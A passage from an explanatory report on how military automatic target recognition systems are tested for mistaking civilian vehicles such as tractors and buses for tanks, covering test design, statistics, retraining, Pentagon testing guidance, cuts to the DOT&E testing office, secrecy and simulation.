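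If moving the vehicles is too expensive, testers can edit the images. If a detector still reports a tank after they cover the vehicle with a patch of nearby ground, it is responding to the surroundings. Testers can also paste a tractor into the scrub and a tank into the farmyard. Poster and colleagues' thermal experiment with copied vehicles and Shaya's radar tests with blanked-out ones both revealed a dependence on background that ordinary scores had not shown.

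Editing an image can itself cause errors, as when Belloni and colleagues' radar classifier failed on images unlike any in its training. Testers therefore need a control, such as a tank cut out and pasted into another picture of the same place. If the system also fails on that picture, the editing caused the error.

The same shade of grey can stand for different amounts of radiation in different thermal images. Poster and colleagues stretched each DSIAC image so that its darkest pixel became black and its brightest became white. A tractor cut from one image could therefore look too hot or too cold when pasted into another. Their own copies stayed within one image, which avoided the problem. Testers who combine images should use the original sensor readings, before software converts them to grey levels.

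Developers can also use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a label. If the map highlights the ground, that suggests the system is relying on the background. A map that highlights the vehicle doesn't prove that the system is sound, because it may be centred on a hot engine, which tanks and tractors both have.

### Stating the limits and testing again

Testers should report a false-call rate together with the test conditions, for example "tested on 150 buses at 1 to 2 kilometres, from ground level, in dry weather from June to August, with this camera". The onboard software can then stop reporting targets or alert a person when the distance, date or temperature is outside those limits, though it may not flag a type of vehicle that no tester filmed.

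Monitoring can catch some of those cases. If a system normally labels about 29 of every 1,000 vehicles as tanks, a jump to 60 is too large to be chance. It may mean that a tank column has arrived or that the harvest has begun, so a person has to look at the images. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), requested by the US Air Force, recommends equipping AI systems in service to record their own performance. Its chapter on testing, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, notes that many commercial monitoring tools assume a constant, fast connection, which forces in the field often lack.

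Retraining can remove one error and introduce another. When VS and colleagues adapted a detector to thermal images, it got better at recognising the T-72 but worse at recognising the pickup. The National Academies therefore recommend that the armed forces test any substantial update to a system that can contribute to lethal effects before putting it into service. The Academies expect small updates to need less testing. Repeating the whole look-alike test after every update to a recogniser would be safer, and replaying stored images takes little effort. Testers should also repeat the test after compressing a network, using the version that will run on the drone.

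Repeating a test on the same images makes it less informative, because a developer who studies each failure and retrains to fix it is in effect training on the test. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck. A system with a true false-call rate of 0.05% has a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 encounters without one. If the developer submits 14 versions that are no better, each tested on new vehicles, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

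Testers can keep some vehicles and places secret from the developer and add new ones regularly. Poster and colleagues set aside a fifth of their selected DSIAC frames for later use, but those frames come from the same clips as the rest, so they can't replace new footage. *Standing on Open Shoulders* handled a growing archive more carefully. In its final run, 26,864 groups of images stayed in their existing sets, and only 493 new groups needed assigning. If engineers split all their images afresh each time, every test image will soon have been used to train some earlier version. One participant in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* described this cause of leakage.

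### Operating conditions in radar research

Radar researchers have shared names for easy and hard tests. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes the two kinds used with MSTAR. Under standard operating conditions, the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and equipment as in training, but the radar images them from other directions and at another elevation angle. Under extended operating conditions, the differences are larger. The radar may point down much more steeply, parts of the vehicle may have moved, or the vehicle may be a different version of the same type.

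*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes typical test settings. The training images are taken at an elevation angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15, 30 or 45 degrees. Other tests use different versions of the BMP-2 and T-72 or add noise to the images.

The shared names make methods easier to compare. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares many MSTAR methods under both sets of conditions. Studies of the thermal DSIAC images are harder to compare because each team chooses its own training and test distances.

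Even the extended conditions are a weak test of whether a system will mistake a tractor for a tank. They mostly change one thing at a time and test whether the system can still recognise known vehicles. A network could do well on a T-72 at 45 degrees and still classify every bulldozer as a tank. The standard conditions are an even weaker test, because the same individual vehicles appear in training and testing.

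### American guidance and tools

In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and relied mostly on ad hoc methods. The Pentagon's central testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had not yet published department-wide guidance on AI. An official from that office told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be" and asked how much testing is enough.

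With the 3/n rule, testers can answer that question for one vehicle type under one set of conditions. They still have to choose which vehicles and conditions to include, and that choice matters at least as much. The Air Force traditionally divides testing into development tests, which check a design against its specification, and operational tests, which check whether it works in realistic use. The committee also found that this division doesn't suit software that changes every few weeks.

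The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has since worked on a more systematic approach. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes tests of the model alone, of the model within a larger system, of the whole system on realistic missions, and of how well it helps people make decisions. All four matter for catching a tractor mislabeled as a tank. A model might pass on stored images but fail with the drone's own camera, and an operator might not notice the wrong label. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* includes self-assessment questions for military teams about whether they monitor systems continuously and use metrics that suit the task, but these questions don't set a required error rate.

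CDAO also funds the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible software tools for testing AI models. A call to industry, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, focused on models that classify images or detect objects, as thermal recognisers do. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a contractor's page, lists two of the tools, one that draws saliency maps and one that tests a model's robustness to natural changes in images. Kitware calls military AI testing "quite fragmented" because programmes build separate tools that may not work together. Shared tools should make tests cheaper and easier to compare, but the tests will still need thermal images of buses and tractors.

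Testers may also lack access to the training data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include a scientist from DOT&E, argue that many test methods from AI research don't suit military programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A government tester who can't see the training images can't check whether a test vehicle was among them. Contracts could solve this by requiring the developer to give testers a list of the training vehicles, places, dates and cameras.

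### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

DOT&E has lost much of its staff since the National Academies' study. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), saying that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

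According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee tests. Some of the remaining staff had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and a halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the testing office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 but only 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programmes removed from oversight had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop isn't an exact measure of lost scrutiny.

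Programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition receive less oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes. The GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Its audit covered weapons in general, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone tests recognition software. Still, a held-out test with thousands of encounters takes specialists and time, and DOT&E now has less of both.

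### Secrecy

Outsiders can also see less of the results. In August 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that DOT&E had taken its annual reports off its public website, including some that had been there for years. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. Two members of Congress replied that publishing them helps ensure the armed forces fix serious faults.

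A table of the conditions in which a system misses tanks would help an enemy. The rate at which it mistakes school buses for tanks would reveal much less and would tell the public more about the danger to civilians. An army could publish that rate, along with the number of buses tested, and keep the rest secret.

Secrecy also limits the research behind the tests. Ratches explains that realistic military thermal images are usually classified, so universities have had to work with images of civilian vehicles on American highways. He thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to predict battlefield performance from tests on those images. A look-alike test needs tanks and civilian vehicles filmed with the same camera, but the researchers with images of civilian traffic have not been the ones with images of tanks.

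### Simulation as a substitute

Simulation could supply the thousands of encounters that filming can't. The National Academies suggest that the armed forces test updates in a realistic virtual environment and invest in software that generates artificial data. A simulator can place a bulldozer in rain at dawn as easily as in sunshine at noon, and it can change only the background.

But the best direct evidence suggests that simulation is least reliable for false alarms. Ratches describes a comparison published in 2000 that tested one recognition program on real and simulated images. The program detected a similar share of targets in both, but its false-alarm rates were very different. He suspects that the simulated backgrounds contained different target-like objects, and warns that simulated sensor noise may also differ from real noise. Today's simulators are much better, but related problems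 remain. According to Doolittle Institute's *Autonomous Target Recognition*, the Air Force's munitions researchers are interested in ways to predict recognition performance and to make training on synthetic targets carry over to real ones.

Testers can measure how much simulated results differ from real ones by filming some vehicles and simulating the same scenes. If a system mistakes 10% of the real tractors for tanks but only 2% of the simulated ones, its error rate in simulation is a poor guide to its error rate on real tractors, even over 6,000 simulated encounters. Testers would do better to use the simulator's speed to search thousands of combinations of conditions for likely failures, then film those cases with real vehicles.

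### The cost of a real test

Filming costs much less than most weapons tests. Recording ten vehicles of each of the seven types, with 18 one-minute clips per vehicle as in the DSIAC scheme, would produce 21 hours of footage. The crew would spend far longer borrowing harvesters, waiting for rain and travelling between sites, and would have to return in other seasons.

For that effort, testers would have a good chance of finding any serious confusion, but could not show that errors are rare. Showing an error rate below 2% for each type would take about 150 error-free encounters per type, or 1,050 different vehicles in all. Showing a rate below 0.05% would take about 42,000 vehicles. Passing traffic could supply enough buses and lorries if the testers used many sites, but it would be much harder to find that many combine harvesters and bulldozers. A developer who can't afford the larger test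 can still sell the system as an aid to analysts, without claiming that it is safe to use alone.

### What no test can cover

The National Academies consider it certain that AI models will be used in conditions missing from their training data. Test data will also miss some of these conditions. Someone may drive a new make of excavator, fit a bus with armour or tow a tractor on a trailer, and an enemy may deliberately change how its vehicles look. More testing also will not make it possible to tell a tank from a tractor when distance has made their heat images identical, or to establish whether a bus is carrying soldiers or children.

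Testers can roughly estimate how a system would treat an unfamiliar vehicle by training it seven times, leaving out a different type of look-alike each time, and measuring how often it mistakes the missing type for a target. An eighth type chosen in the same way as those seven would have a one-in-eight chance of being mistaken for a target more often than any of them. But the vehicles that nobody thought to include were not chosen that way, so the true chance may be higher.
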